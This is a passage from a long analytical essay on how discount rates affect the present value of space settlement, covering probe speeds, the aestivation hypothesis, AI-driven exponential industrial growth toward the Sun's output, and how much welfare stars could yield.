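Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) make the most detailed case for high speeds in *Eternity in six hours*. They propose launching small self-replicating probes from fixed installations such as coilguns, powered by a swarm of mirrors around the Sun. The probe then needs fuel only to stop, so its speed is limited by how much its rocket can slow it down. For a 30-gram payload, they settle on three designs: a 35-tonne fission rocket at 50 percent of light speed, a 15-tonne fusion rocket at 80 percent, and a 5-kilogram antimatter rocket at 99 percent.

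The mass of fuel needed rises so steeply with speed that each type of rocket has a practical top speed. A fission rocket would need a mass of about 31 tonnes to stop from half the speed of light, but 32 million tonnes to stop from 80 percent of it. Launching fusion probes towards every galaxy in their range would use about six hours of the Sun's energy output, which gives the paper its title.

Those probes coast, and the expansion of space slows them. They eventually reach galaxies that are now 4, 7.6 and 13.3 billion light-years away. By Ord's rule that range is proportional to a steady speed, a probe that accelerated repeatedly to maintain half of light speed would reach about 8 billion light-years, so coasting roughly halves the range in the slowest case. This slowing doesn't matter within the Milky Way.

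Dust is a more serious problem for a discounter. Armstrong and Sandberg name the density of intergalactic dust and the efficiency of the rockets as the weakest points in their design. At 99 percent of light speed, they allow 40 probes per galaxy so that one survives, and if large dust particles were ten times as common, leaving the Local Group would be problematic. Dust is much denser inside galaxies, so they concede that launching directly from the Sun at these speeds may be impossible and suggest staging points a few thousand parsecs (about 10,000 light-years) outside the galaxy. The delay is trivial on a cosmic scale, but the distance is far beyond the 400 light-years that matter at a 1 percent discount rate. At ordinary discount rates, the relevant speed is therefore the one ships can manage in the dusty disc.

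Tarsney assumes travel at a tenth of light speed partly for this reason. He cites Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send very small probes to nearby stars at about a fifth of light speed, which appears feasible with modest shielding. He also argues that larger probes could keep their collision risk low by being long and thin. His most pessimistic comparison is Voyager 1, which is leaving the solar system at 0.000057 times the speed of light. At that speed, the stars outweigh the Sun only if the discount rate is below about 0.0024 percent.

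The choice of travel speed matters because present value rises with the cube of speed as long as the stars are evenly spread. Going from a tenth to half of light speed multiplies the total by 125, and going from half to 99 percent multiplies it by almost eight. The full increase, a factor of about 970, has the same effect as dividing the discount rate by 5.6. Speed matters far less at much lower discount rates, because the galaxy runs out of new stars to reach. At a discount rate of one in a million a year, moving from a tenth of light speed to light speed only about doubles the total.

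A frontier can also advance much more slowly than its ships travel. Suppose settlers travel five light-years at half of light speed, then spend 500 years building the next ships, the replication time of an early probe design that Armstrong and Sandberg cite. Each hop takes 510 years, so the frontier advances at just under 1 percent of light speed, and by the cube law its present value is more than 100,000 times smaller than if the settlers had never paused. Armstrong and Sandberg avoid this slowdown by sending probes straight to every target instead of in hops. The pause then delays each star's output but not the arrival at the next star. At a 1 percent discount rate, a 500-year delay would still leave less than 1 percent of the value, while the 31 years they allow for turning Mercury into solar collectors would leave 73 percent.

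### Waiting for a colder universe

The quantities discussed so far grow no faster than the cube of time. Under the aestivation hypothesis, the amount of computation that a given store of energy can support would grow exponentially. To aestivate is to sleep through a hot season. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) proposed in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that advanced civilizations might be doing this on a cosmic scale, which would explain why we see no sign of them.

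The argument starts from Landauer's principle, that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. Computers can avoid much of this heat by working reversibly, but correcting errors still requires erasing bits. As space expands, the radiation that fills it cools, so the same amount of energy can erase more bits later. Cooling stops after about 1.4 trillion years, when the temperature falls to that of the faint radiation always present in an accelerating universe. A unit of energy could then power about 10^30 times as much computation as today. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the mass of the Earth could power more computation then than the entire observable universe could now.

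They discuss discounting briefly and don't set a rate. They expect advanced civilizations to have long time horizons, because they would have reduced the risks that make it sensible to prefer the present, and because only patient civilizations carry out very long projects. They also argue that it may not make sense to discount welfare, as opposed to goods. Their most distinctive point is that a civilization able to pause its own minds might discount by experienced time. A trillion years of sleep would then feel like an instant and add no discount, so even a civilization "with some temporal discounting" could rationally wait.

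If the discount rate δ applies to calendar time, the discount factor falls as e^(−δt), while the gain from waiting t years grows as e^(Ht), where H is the long-run expansion rate of the universe. Waiting is worthwhile only if δ is less than H. A gain of 10^30 over 1.4 trillion years means that H is about 69 (the natural logarithm of 10^30) divided by 1.4 trillion, or 5 × 10^−11 a year. At a discount rate equal to H, welfare loses half its weight in 14 billion years, about the present age of the universe. At 0.1 percent a year, the discount factor over 1.4 trillion years is about 10^(−600 million), far too small for a gain of 10^30 to offset.

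A shorter wait raises the threshold only slightly. Sandberg and colleagues mention a possible stopping point after about 270 billion years, when quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors. The gain by then is about 3 × 10^8, which puts the threshold at 7 × 10^−11. The same limit applies to risk, because hazards accumulate with calendar time even while minds sleep. Even without any impatience, the longer wait would be a bad bet if the yearly chance of something destroying the sleeping civilization or its stores were more than about one in 20 billion.

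The physics is also in doubt. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, point out that a computer need not release its waste heat into the cosmic background. The universe is full of systems not yet in equilibrium, such as two bodies at different temperatures. These can absorb the disorder from erased bits at a fixed rate of exchange, so using them now gives up no later gain. On this account, until a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and run it down to a uniform temperature, it gains nothing by waiting, and any positive discount rate makes early use better.

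Bennett and colleagues warn that their model is also crude, and that the thinning of the background radiation could undermine both arguments. But in their model, the cooling of this radiation favors early expansion, because a civilization can use even matter with no useful energy left to hold trapped radiation and exploit later differences in temperature.

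## Exponential industrial growth inside the solar system

The frontier calculations use the Sun's full output as their baseline, and the reference case assumes industry will reach that level 100 years from now. Today's industry uses about one part in 20 trillion of that output. Growing from today's level to the Sun's full output would therefore multiply energy use by about 100 times as much as expanding from the Sun to all 200 billion stars in the Milky Way. This earlier growth could also be exponential, because industry would not yet need to wait for ships to reach other stars. Until industry uses all of the Sun's output, the discount rate should therefore be compared with an exponential growth rate rather than with cubic growth.

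### Two exponentials and a ceiling

Suppose that value starts at today's level, grows at a rate g until it is M times as high, and then stays there. Growth stops at the time T when e^(gT) = M, so

T = ln(M)/g.

This is the moment of saturation. The discount factor by then is e^(−δT), which equals M^(−δ/g). Multiplying it by M gives the discounted height of the plateau, P, as a multiple of today's level:

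P = M^(1−δ/g).

If today's value is one unit a year, the climb adds (P − 1)/(g − δ) to the present value and the plateau adds P/δ. An economy that never grows is worth 1/δ. Dividing the sum by this gives the gain from growth:

gain = (gP − δ)/(g − δ).

When g is larger than δ, the gain is roughly P and can be enormous. When δ is larger, P is close to zero and the gain approaches δ/(δ − g), which does not depend on M, so a person who discounts faster than the economy grows has no reason to care how high the ceiling is. When the two rates are equal, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, but integrating directly gives 1 + ln(M).

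The ratio of the Sun's output to human energy use gives a rough value for M. *Future Exponential Economic Growth in Space*, by Harry Jones of NASA's Ames Research Center, puts the Sun's output at 3.85 × 10^26 watts. Its figure for human energy use, 1.5 × 10^13 watts, is out of date, so the calculation here uses 1.8 × 10^13 watts, from *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* by Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. The ratio is about 2 × 10^13, whose natural logarithm is 30.6, so industry would have to double about 44 times to use the Sun's full output.

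The exact ratio matters little, because a factor-of-two error changes the number of doublings by only one. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a 3,000-fold increase in energy capture on Earth and a further billionfold increase in space. Together these make a 3 × 10^12-fold increase, which would end growth about three doublings sooner.

At 3 percent growth, saturation takes 1,021 years. The table shows how much of the value at saturation remains after discounting at different rates, assuming for now that value is proportional to energy.

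| Discount rate | Discounted height of the plateau | Gain over an economy that never grows | Share of value after saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 × 10^8 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 67% |
| 2% | 27,000 | 81,000 | 33% |
| 3% | 1 | 32 | 3% |
| 4% | 0.00004 | 4 | 0.0009% |
| 5% | 1 × 10^−9 | 2.5 | 5 × 10^−8 % |

When the growth rate g is well above the discount rate δ, the plateau's share of the total value is close to 1 − δ/g, so the plateau holds more than half of the value only if growth is at least twice the discount rate. At a 2 percent discount rate, two-thirds of the value comes during the growth phase, mostly in the last two centuries before saturation. The early centuries contribute little whether most of the value comes before or after saturation.

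Slower industrial growth reduces total discounted value but increases the share that arrives in the far future. If industry grows 3 percent a year until it reaches a plateau, and the discount rate is 1 percent, 78 percent of the value arrives after year 1,000. If industry reached the same plateau in year 100, its discounted value on reaching the plateau would be 10,000 times as high, but only about a ten-thousandth of the plateau's value would arrive after year 1,000.

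Industry that doubles every year reaches saturation in 44 years. Even at a 5 percent discount rate, the discount factor falls only to 0.11 over that time, so the plateau is worth 2.2 × 10^12 times today's level.

At a given discount rate, the discounted height of the plateau depends only on M, the total growth factor, and T, the number of years until the plateau is reached, whatever the path of growth. The discount rate that cancels the whole increase is ln(M)/T, or about 31 percent a year if the plateau is reached in 100 years, 15 percent for 200 years, 6 percent for 500 and 3 percent for 1,000. These are also the average growth rates needed to reach the plateau in those times, so the reference date of 100 years implies an average doubling time of about 2.3 years.

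### Why exponential growth must stop

Without a ceiling, growth at any rate above δ would give an infinite present value. Holden Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* explains why there must be one. At 2 percent a year, the world economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Yearly doubling would reach the same limit within about 250 years, and monthly doubling within 20. Karnofsky concludes that growth of a few percent a year is temporary and will end in stagnation, collapse, or a burst of much faster growth that soon exhausts the remaining room for growth.

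Energy runs out much sooner than atoms. *The future of growth* (2017) describes a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, who assumed that energy use grows by 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold each century. At that rate, energy use would equal the Sun's output in about 1,350 years and the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500. The essay adds that humanity could not reach the second level that soon, because no ship can cross a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide in 2,500 years.

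In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky addresses some readers' objection that creativity could keep improving life without using more material. If they are right, welfare could keep growing after energy use levels off. But to sustain exponential growth, the welfare from each unit of energy would have to grow exponentially forever. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* rejects this possibility, arguing that efficiency cannot rise without limit. Computing also has a physical limit. *The future of growth* cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that computers would take about 250 years to reach it if their performance doubled every two years.

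On Earth, heat could stop growth long before the Sun's output does. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate the time to each of several limits as k/r, where r is the growth rate and k is a constant for that limit. This has the same form as ln(M)/g. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their work, focuses on the limit at which waste heat from fuels or fusion would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. For this limit k is about 10, so growth at 15 percent a year would reach it in 67 years and growth at 3 percent in about 330. According to the post, the planet would become uninhabitable well before then. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) applies the same reasoning to any Earth-like planet whose inhabitants keep increasing their energy use exponentially.

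A k of 10 means growth by a factor of about 22,000, or 14 of the 44 doublings. Solar power on the ground mostly avoids the heating problem, because it uses sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, but its maximum output is lower. Binder calculates that panels covering all of Earth's land would supply 6 × 10^15 watts, about 330 times what people use now. Forethought's 3,000-fold increase is larger but is still fewer than 12 doublings. Industry would have to complete the remaining 30 or so doublings in space, probably with a swarm of collectors around the Sun, known as a Dyson sphere.

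Most of the gain therefore depends on leaving the planet. If industry stopped growing at 3,000 times its present size, growth at 3 percent a year would end after about 270 years, and the plateau, discounted at 1 percent a year, would be about 200 times today's level instead of 700 million times. With yearly doubling and a 5 percent discount rate, it would be about 1,700 times instead of two trillion.

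### How fast automated industry could grow

Industry growing at 3 percent a year would take a thousand years to reach the Sun's full output, but artificial intelligence could make it grow much faster by replacing human workers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, even with no new technology beyond the AI and robots.

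Binder bases his estimate on US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and on data about the equipment each one needs. He assumes that robots and computer chips replace human labor, and that the same economy must manufacture them. He then uses a method of John von Neumann's to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole economy can grow. Such an economy grows faster than today's mainly because it can reinvest more of its output. Today people consume about four-fifths of output, and extra factories would be of little use without workers to staff them.

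Binder's more technical account, *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, starts with a growth rate of about 0.79 a year, which would double output in ten or eleven months. Poorer mineral ores reduce the rate by only about 0.02. Construction delays matter more, lengthening the doubling time to around a year, because capital tied up in an unfinished factory cannot produce more capital. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. One that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years, though Binder expects this gap to narrow as solar panels and batteries become cheaper. His result agrees with several earlier estimates that assume full automation, including one by Davidson and Hadshar (2025).

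Discounting can also slow growth itself, since people who discount the future more heavily save less. In the standard model of saving that Binder uses, the best growth rate is (λ − δ)/η, where λ is the fastest possible growth rate, δ is the discount rate, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If λ is 69 percent (yearly doubling) and η is 2, raising the discount rate from 1 to 5 percent reduces growth only from 34 to 32 percent.

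Reaching this pace would take time. Binder expects the first doubling to take several years because robots and the machine tools needed to build them are scarce today. *The AI industrial explosion, part 2* shows that a larger initial investment brings the first doubling forward without changing the eventual growth rate. At a 5 percent discount rate, a ten-year delay removes 39 percent of the value, which is small beside a gain measured in trillions.

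Binder's later estimates imply faster growth and are more speculative. *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* models an economy that can choose among production methods used since 1947. Older methods used more labor and less machinery, which would suit an economy with cheap robots, and output could then double every four to eight months. Part 4 describes a lightweight solar power system that could reproduce itself in ten days to a month. This bound considers only the energy sector, and Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips might take longer because their supply chains are more complex.

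*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reaches a similar range using a different method. It calculates that robots could earn enough in six months to pay for doubling their number, and mentions duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in under two days, as an example of how fast a physical system can reproduce. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) regards such biological comparisons as weak evidence. It also notes that hardly anyone has studied how long AI would need to build a Dyson sphere. Binder's calculations all concern industry on Earth, so applying his rates to the 30 or so doublings in space is an extrapolation.

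Actual robot production only partly supports such speeds. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds an average doubling time of about three years across all robot types. Production of humanoid robots doubles every six months, but from a base of only about 16,000 in 2025. The supply of precision gears currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year.

Economists disagree about whether growth would accelerate much. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, considered a roughly tenfold acceleration and reviewed nine objections to it, including regulation and production bottlenecks, but found none of them decisive. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several forecasts. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests growth of 30 percent a year or more by the end of this decade. In a scenario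 based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, growth reaches 18 percent in 2045 and stays there. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates imply that AI will add only about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth over a decade.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) presents the most detailed sceptical model. It treats production as a chain of tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so slowly improving tasks limit total output however well machines do the rest. Jones and Tonetti fit the model to the history of US automation and extend it to future research as well as production. The model projects output only 4 percent higher by 2040 than under steady growth, and 19 percent higher by 2060.

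*Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk by the two economists, gives an example of the mechanism: infinite productivity in all of today's software tasks would raise GDP by only about 2 percent.

The model still allows explosive growth. On all three paths that Jones and Tonetti simulate, growth rises to at least 5 percent a year within about 75 years. If machines eventually do every task, income becomes infinite in about two centuries, which in practice means that growth continues until something outside the model limits it. If people must always do some tasks, growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which human workers improve. Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers are preliminary, in part because they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks had been automated.

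The disagreement is largely about how soon and how completely machines will replace people. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post on the model, reports that the model's fastest scenario reaches 13 percent growth by 2040. The post's author expects automation to come sooner and growth to reach at least 30 percent as a result. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's results with a model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

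Binder replies that a few human tasks would not hold growth back for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. He expects that by then machines would be able to do the last task too.

A 20-fold increase accounts for only about four of the 44 doublings, so the reply depends on that expectation. Even if all eight billion people worked 2,000 hours a year in a Sun-sized industry, each portion the size of today's world economy would get less than an hour of human labor a year. Growth on this scale therefore requires almost complete automation, at least in the industries that build more industry.

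Binder forecasts physical output, while the economists Jones and Tonetti forecast output at market prices. Machines could make vast quantities of steel and solar panels while childcare stayed scarce and took up most of people's spending. Energy use could then approach the Sun's output without comparable growth in GDP. A reader of Binder's series asked who would buy so many goods, and another replied that an arms race could absorb any amount of production. An arms race might keep industry growing, but it is a poor reason to expect welfare to grow too.

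The next table extends each estimate to the Sun's full output, ignoring any limit that would stop it earlier.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Limit considered | Years to saturation | Discounted plateau at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use growing at 3% | 23 years | None | 1,021 | 1 × 10^−9 |
| Jones and Tonetti, 5% growth | 14 years | Tasks that only people do, on one path | 630 | 0.5 |
| Korinek and Suh, 18% growth | 4.2 years | None | 185 | 2 × 10^9 |
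| Aschenbrenner, 30% growth | 2.6 years | None | 117 | 6 × 10^10 |
| Binder, no fossil fuels | 2 years | Minerals, far above today's output | 88 | 2 × 10^11 |
| Binder, everything reinvested | 1 year | Cheap oil, after severalfold growth | 44 | 2 × 10^12 |
| *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* | 4–8 months | Existing and past methods only | 15–29 | 5–10 × 10^12 |
| *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, energy sector only | 10 days to a month | 330 times today's power, on land | 1–4 | 2 × 10^13 |

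At a 5 percent discount rate, replacing Jones and Tonetti's growth rate with Binder's yearly doubling raises the plateau from half of today's level to two trillion times that level. At 1 percent, it raises the plateau from 4 × 10^10 to 1 × 10^13, a factor of about 350. The Sun's resources therefore matter enormously to someone with a 1 percent discount rate under either growth rate, but whether they matter to someone with a 5 percent discount rate depends on which growth rate is right.

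Growth could also slow down. *The future of growth* observes that world economic growth fell from about 6 percent a year in the mid-1960s to about 3 percent, and suggests that growth may already have peaked. If energy use grew at only 1 percent a year, saturation would take more than 3,000 years, and a 1 percent discount rate would cancel the whole increase.

### From the Sun to the frontier

After saturation, more energy must come from other stars. Ships would reach the nearest, in Alpha Centauri, in about four years at light speed or 43 years at a tenth of that speed. If each star began supplying energy as soon as ships arrived, cubic growth would account for most of the energy supply within decades of the first launch.

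Using all of the Sun's output does not always end exponential growth immediately. Expansion to other stars can support growth at a rate g for as long as the number of stars available, 1 + (4/3)πnv³t³, stays above e^(gt). If the frontier moves at light speed, 3 percent growth can continue from shortly after launch until about year 480, when the civilization holds nearly two million stars, but 15 percent growth can last only about 50 years. Above about 29 percent, the number of stars never catches up with e^(gt), and growth slows as soon as the Sun's output is fully used. At a tenth of light speed, this threshold is 2.9 percent, so even today's 3 percent growth would have to slow at that point.

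New settlements would not be productive on arrival, and their industrial growth rate determines how long they take to become so. Suppose a ship carries equipment equivalent to a millionth of today's world industry. Its settlement needs 64 doublings to use the full output of a star like the Sun. If industry doubles every year, this takes 64 years, and discounting at 1 percent a year over that delay leaves 53 percent of the star's value. If industry grows 3 percent a year, it takes about 1,480 years, and the same discount rate leaves less than a millionth of the value. The large frontier totals at a 1 percent discount rate therefore depend on both fast ships and fast industrial growth around every new star.

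A civilization with slow growth could recover some of this loss by launching before saturation. Accelerating one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-tonne fission probes to half the speed of light takes about 5 × 10^20 joules, or ten months of humanity's present energy use, ignoring inefficiencies. At 3 percent growth, industry would be 1,000 times its present size in about 230 years, nearly 800 years before saturation, and could supply that energy in under eight hours. At a 1 percent discount rate, launching then would make the frontier's discounted value about 2,700 times as large as launching at saturation would.

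## How much welfare a unit of resources yields

Star-years measure energy, which a welfare maximizer values only if it sustains someone's life. Both the trillionfold gains from industrial growth and the 100,000-fold gain from a fast frontier at a 1 percent discount rate depend on the assumption that welfare rises in proportion to resources. That assumption affects the totals far more than uncertainty about the number of stars.

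### Settlers and simulated minds

Tarsney works with two estimates of what a star can support. In the scenario he calls "Space Opera," people much like us live on Earth-like planets at familiar population densities, about 300 million to the average star. He admits that this number is "more than a little arbitrary." It is lower than Earth's present population because many stars lack good planets and most are red dwarfs. Bostrom supposes 10 billion biological people per star. In Tarsney's other scenario, "Dyson Spheres," settlers surround each star with computers that run simulated minds, and the average star supports the equivalent of 10^25 happy lives at a time. (His conversion of this figure into units of 10,000 life-years drops a factor of ten.)

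The higher estimate is 3 × 10^16 times the lower one. Since the frontier's value is proportional to 1/δ⁴, moving from the lower estimate to the higher has the same effect as dividing the discount rate by about 13,500. By comparison, replacing the density of stars near the Sun with Tarsney's average for the whole galaxy changes the total by a factor of 180.

The next table gives the present value of a light-speed frontier launched 100 years from now, as a multiple of the value of today's eight billion people continuing forever. It assumes that stars are evenly spread. Accounting for the thinning of the galaxy's disc would more than halve the figures for a 0.1 percent discount rate.

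| Discount rate | 300 million people per star | 10 billion people per star | 10^25 minds per star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.4 million | 110 million | 1 × 10^23 |
| 1% | 1,400 | 46,000 | 5 × 10^19 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 7 | 7 × 10^15 |

At a tenth of light speed, every entry is a thousandth as large. At a 1 percent discount rate, settlement by 300 million people per star would then be worth 1.4 times as much as today's population, and simulated minds would be worth 5 × 10^16 times as much.

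Most of the gap between the two scenarios comes from how much of a star's light they use, and little of it comes from computers. If 10^25 minds share the Sun's output, each gets about 38 watts, more than the roughly 20 watts a living brain uses. At today's energy use of about 2,250 watts per person, the same output could support 1.7 × 10^23 biological people. That is about one-sixtieth of the simulated population and more than 10^14 times Tarsney's biological population. Tarsney's settlers are few because they live on planets, which intercept very little of a star's light. Housing 1.7 × 10^23 people would require enormous artificial habitats, and their bodies alone would have twice the mass of the Earth.

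The same choice affects the value of industrial growth. Counting welfare in proportion to energy assumes that those 10^23 people, or something equally good, will exist. Tarsney's main calculation instead keeps welfare on Earth at roughly its present level. On that assumption, the 44 doublings that take industry to the Sun's full output add nothing to welfare, however quickly they happen.

### Where the figure of 10^25 comes from

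Bostrom gets the estimate of 10^25 minds by dividing 10^42 operations per second by 10^17, his figures for the computing power available from a star and the operations per second of a human brain. He adds that simulating enough of the environment to make experience seem normal would take little additional computing power.

The figure for a star comes from an unpublished 2002 manuscript by Robert Bradbury on "Matrioshka brains," computers made of nested shells around a star. It assumes advanced molecular nanotechnology, which nobody has built, but physical limits at least allow the figure. By Landauer's principle, a colder computer can erase more bits with the same energy. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) calculates an upper limit of about 10^47 bit operations per second for a structure that uses 90 percent of the Sun's output at 290 kelvin,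 roughly room temperature. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) puts the limit for a very large and cold sphere at 10^49, though the returns to size diminish strongly.

Bradbury's figure is therefore 100,000 to 10 million times lower than the limit. The real gap may be smaller, because one operation in an estimate of brain activity could require many bit operations. Reversible computing could raise the limit, but *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) notes that a limit would remain.

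The figure for the brain is also uncertain. Bostrom gives 10^17 as a typical estimate "or less," and Tarsney thinks the resulting number of minds per star could be too low, because a simulation might need to reproduce only the cerebral cortex in detail, or might run more efficient minds unlike ours. Only a very large error in the other direction would change the conclusion. If a mind needed a million times as much computation as Bostrom assumes, a star would still support 10^19 minds.

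It is also uncertain whether a computer that performed the right operations would feel anything. If it would not, the simulated population has no welfare, however good the engineering. Someone who thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that simulated people have welfare would still expect 10^19 lives' worth of welfare per star, over 30 billion times Tarsney's biological estimate. An agent that simply maximizes expected welfare will therefore be guided by the simulated scenario even if it thinks the scenario is almost certainly mistaken.

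The lives would also have to be good. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption, since a civilization able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least the minimum conditions for a worthwhile life. But it might not do so, and if the minds suffered, the same multiplication would make expansion a catastrophe.

### Diminishing returns

Welfare rises in proportion to resources if each new star supports the same number of additional people, with equally good lives, and if the welfare of all these people adds up. Tarsney assumes this for the long run. He grants that people have become better at turning resources into value. For example, a modern physics textbook contains far more information than an ancient one but uses no more material. However, he assumes that such gains level off within a few centuries.

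Welfare does not grow in proportion to resources if the population stays fixed and its members just become richer. Bostrom observes that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of much more modest means. He adds that this may not continue to hold, because future people might spend resources on greater mental powers or longer lives, whose value need not decline so steeply.

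A simple way to model diminishing returns is to let value rise as resources to the power a, where a is between 0 and 1. If a is one-half, four times the resources yield twice the value. A frontier's resources grow as t³, so its value grows as t^(3a). Taking the yearly value of one fully used star as the unit, the integral becomes

present value = [(4/3)πnv³]^a × Γ(3a + 1)/δ^(3a+1).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When a is 1, Γ(4) = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 and the formula reduces to the earlier 8πnv³/δ⁴. When a is one-third, value grows only in proportion to time, and the total is proportional to 1/δ². The discounted value per year then peaks at time 1/δ instead of 3/δ.

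The next table shows the value of a light-speed frontier as a multiple of the value of the Sun alone, with both counted from the same starting date.

| Discount rate | a = 1 | a = 1/2 | a = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | 5,400 | 260 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 170 | 26 |
| 5% | 800 | 15 | 5 |

Diminishing returns also slow the growth of value during the exponential phase. If value is proportional to energy use raised to the power a, and energy use grows at a rate g, value grows at only ag. With a at one-half, 3 percent growth in energy use outpaces discounting only if the discount rate is below 1.5 percent. Raising energy use 2 × 10^13-fold, to the Sun's total output, then raises value only about 4.6 million-fold. If that takes 100 years, a 5 percent discount rate reduces the discounted value to about 31,000 times today's level, compared with 140 billion times when value is proportional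 to energy.

Economists often assume even steeper declines. In Binder's savings model, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If η is 1, value is logarithmic, so each doubling of resources adds the same amount. If η is 2, the setting used earlier, value has a ceiling, and the first doubling of a person's consumption brings half of the total gain possible from consuming more.

If value is the natural logarithm of resources, multiplying resources by e (about 2.7) adds one unit of value. Going from today's energy use to the Sun's full output adds 31 units. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how much of the future's possible value humanity is likely to achieve, puts the number of stars in the affectable universe at 10^22. Going from the Sun alone to all of those stars adds only about 51 more units, the natural logarithm of 10^22.

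Discounting reduces the gain further. At a 1 percent discount rate, a frontier expanding at light speed adds a discount-weighted average of about 8 units a year. The solar system would then account for most of the gain, although it holds only one star in 10^22.

Extra resources yield diminishing returns in welfare when the population is fixed. An agent that adds up welfare across everyone who ever lives would avoid this by creating more people instead of enriching the same ones. For that agent, welfare would stay proportional to resources unless something prevented it from using them that way, for example if the settlers made their own decisions and preferred a small, rich population.

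### Variety and ceilings on value

Adding more people would not restore proportionality if the worth of a life depended on how many similar lives already existed. The philosopher William MacAskill develops a theory of this kind in *The Saturation View* (2026), an essay published by Forethought. He objects that, with fixed resources, most theories of population ethics recommend finding the most efficient kind of happy mind and copying it as many times as possible. He thinks a world of varied, excellent lives is better than a world of identical ones, even if the identical lives are slightly happier.

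On MacAskill's view, additional experiences of nearly the same kind add less and less value, and there is a limit to the value that all possible kinds of experience can add together. Total value is therefore limited, however many stars a civilization settles.

By default, MacAskill assumes that value stays roughly proportional to welfare until near-duplicates become very numerous. A few hundred million settlers per star might stay below that point for a long time. A star with 10^25 simulated minds could pass it early on if most were copies, so the extra minds might add much less value than the same number of distinct minds would. If repeating an experience centuries later also counts as duplication, the value of each year depends on what happens in other years, and no formula that discounts each year separately can give the right total.

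*No Easy Eutopia* argues that a ceiling on value may make no practical difference. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of other civilizations, humanity can change the total only slightly. A curve is almost straight over such a small range, so the value humanity adds is again roughly proportional to its resources. Proportionality fails only if the ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough for humanity to approach.

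A low ceiling can also make expansion harmful. Suppose that good and bad experiences have separate ceilings, and that one star system full of good lives gets halfway to the ceiling on good. *No Easy Eutopia* points out that in a civilization of 10^22 stars, a single star's worth of bad experiences would then cancel at least half of the achievable value. So once the good has nearly reached its ceiling, settling more stars makes the total worse if even a tiny proportion of the experiences there are bad.

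On views where value is proportional to resources, by contrast, the essay argues that an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible, because 20 billion galaxies are within reach. This comparison assumes no discounting. At a 1 percent discount rate, practically all the value that any frontier could produce lies inside the Milky Way. Discounting does not affect the essay's other point, that the best uses of resources may be far better than typical ones. A civilization could therefore control every star in the formula and still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value.

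### Calendar time and experienced time

Simulated minds might run faster than brains. If a mind lives through 100 years in each calendar year and discounts over the time it experiences, a 1 percent rate becomes 100 percent per calendar year. In PhilGoetz's fast-thinking civilization, a 6.9 percent rate becomes 693 percent per calendar year, and the discount factor is about 10^−13 by the time light could reach Alpha Centauri.

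But faster minds also live more per calendar year. If each mind lives 100 years per calendar year, this offsets the higher discount rate for a constant population, since 100/(100δ) is still 1/δ. For a growing frontier, however, the total is multiplied by 100 and divided by 100⁴, so it falls to a millionth of what it was. At a discount rate of 1 percent per experienced year, the other stars would add only about 4 percent to the value of the Sun, even if expansion happened at light speed.

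Running minds faster adds to total experience only if there is spare computing power. Bostrom's 10^42 operations per second can run 10^25 minds at normal speed or 10^23 minds at 100 times that speed, with the same total experience each calendar year. If a civilization already uses all of that power, the faster speed cuts the Sun's value to a hundredth and the frontier's value to a hundred-millionth when welfare is discounted by experienced time. Under calendar discounting, the change in speed makes no difference.

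Carl Shulman, replying to PhilGoetz, pointed out that a mind could avoid the higher rate by going into digital or cryonic storage, as in the aestivation hypothesis, while self-replicating probes settled the galaxy. The stars would then be worth waiting for, even under the discounting rule that makes them almost worthless to a mind that stays awake.

Only risks that continue while the mind sleeps would limit how long it should wait. Suppose these risks have a yearly hazard rate h, and the value of waking after t years is proportional to the number of stars then held, which grows as t³. The expected value of waking is then proportional to t³e^(−ht), which is highest at t = 3/h. At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, the mind should sleep for 3,000 years.

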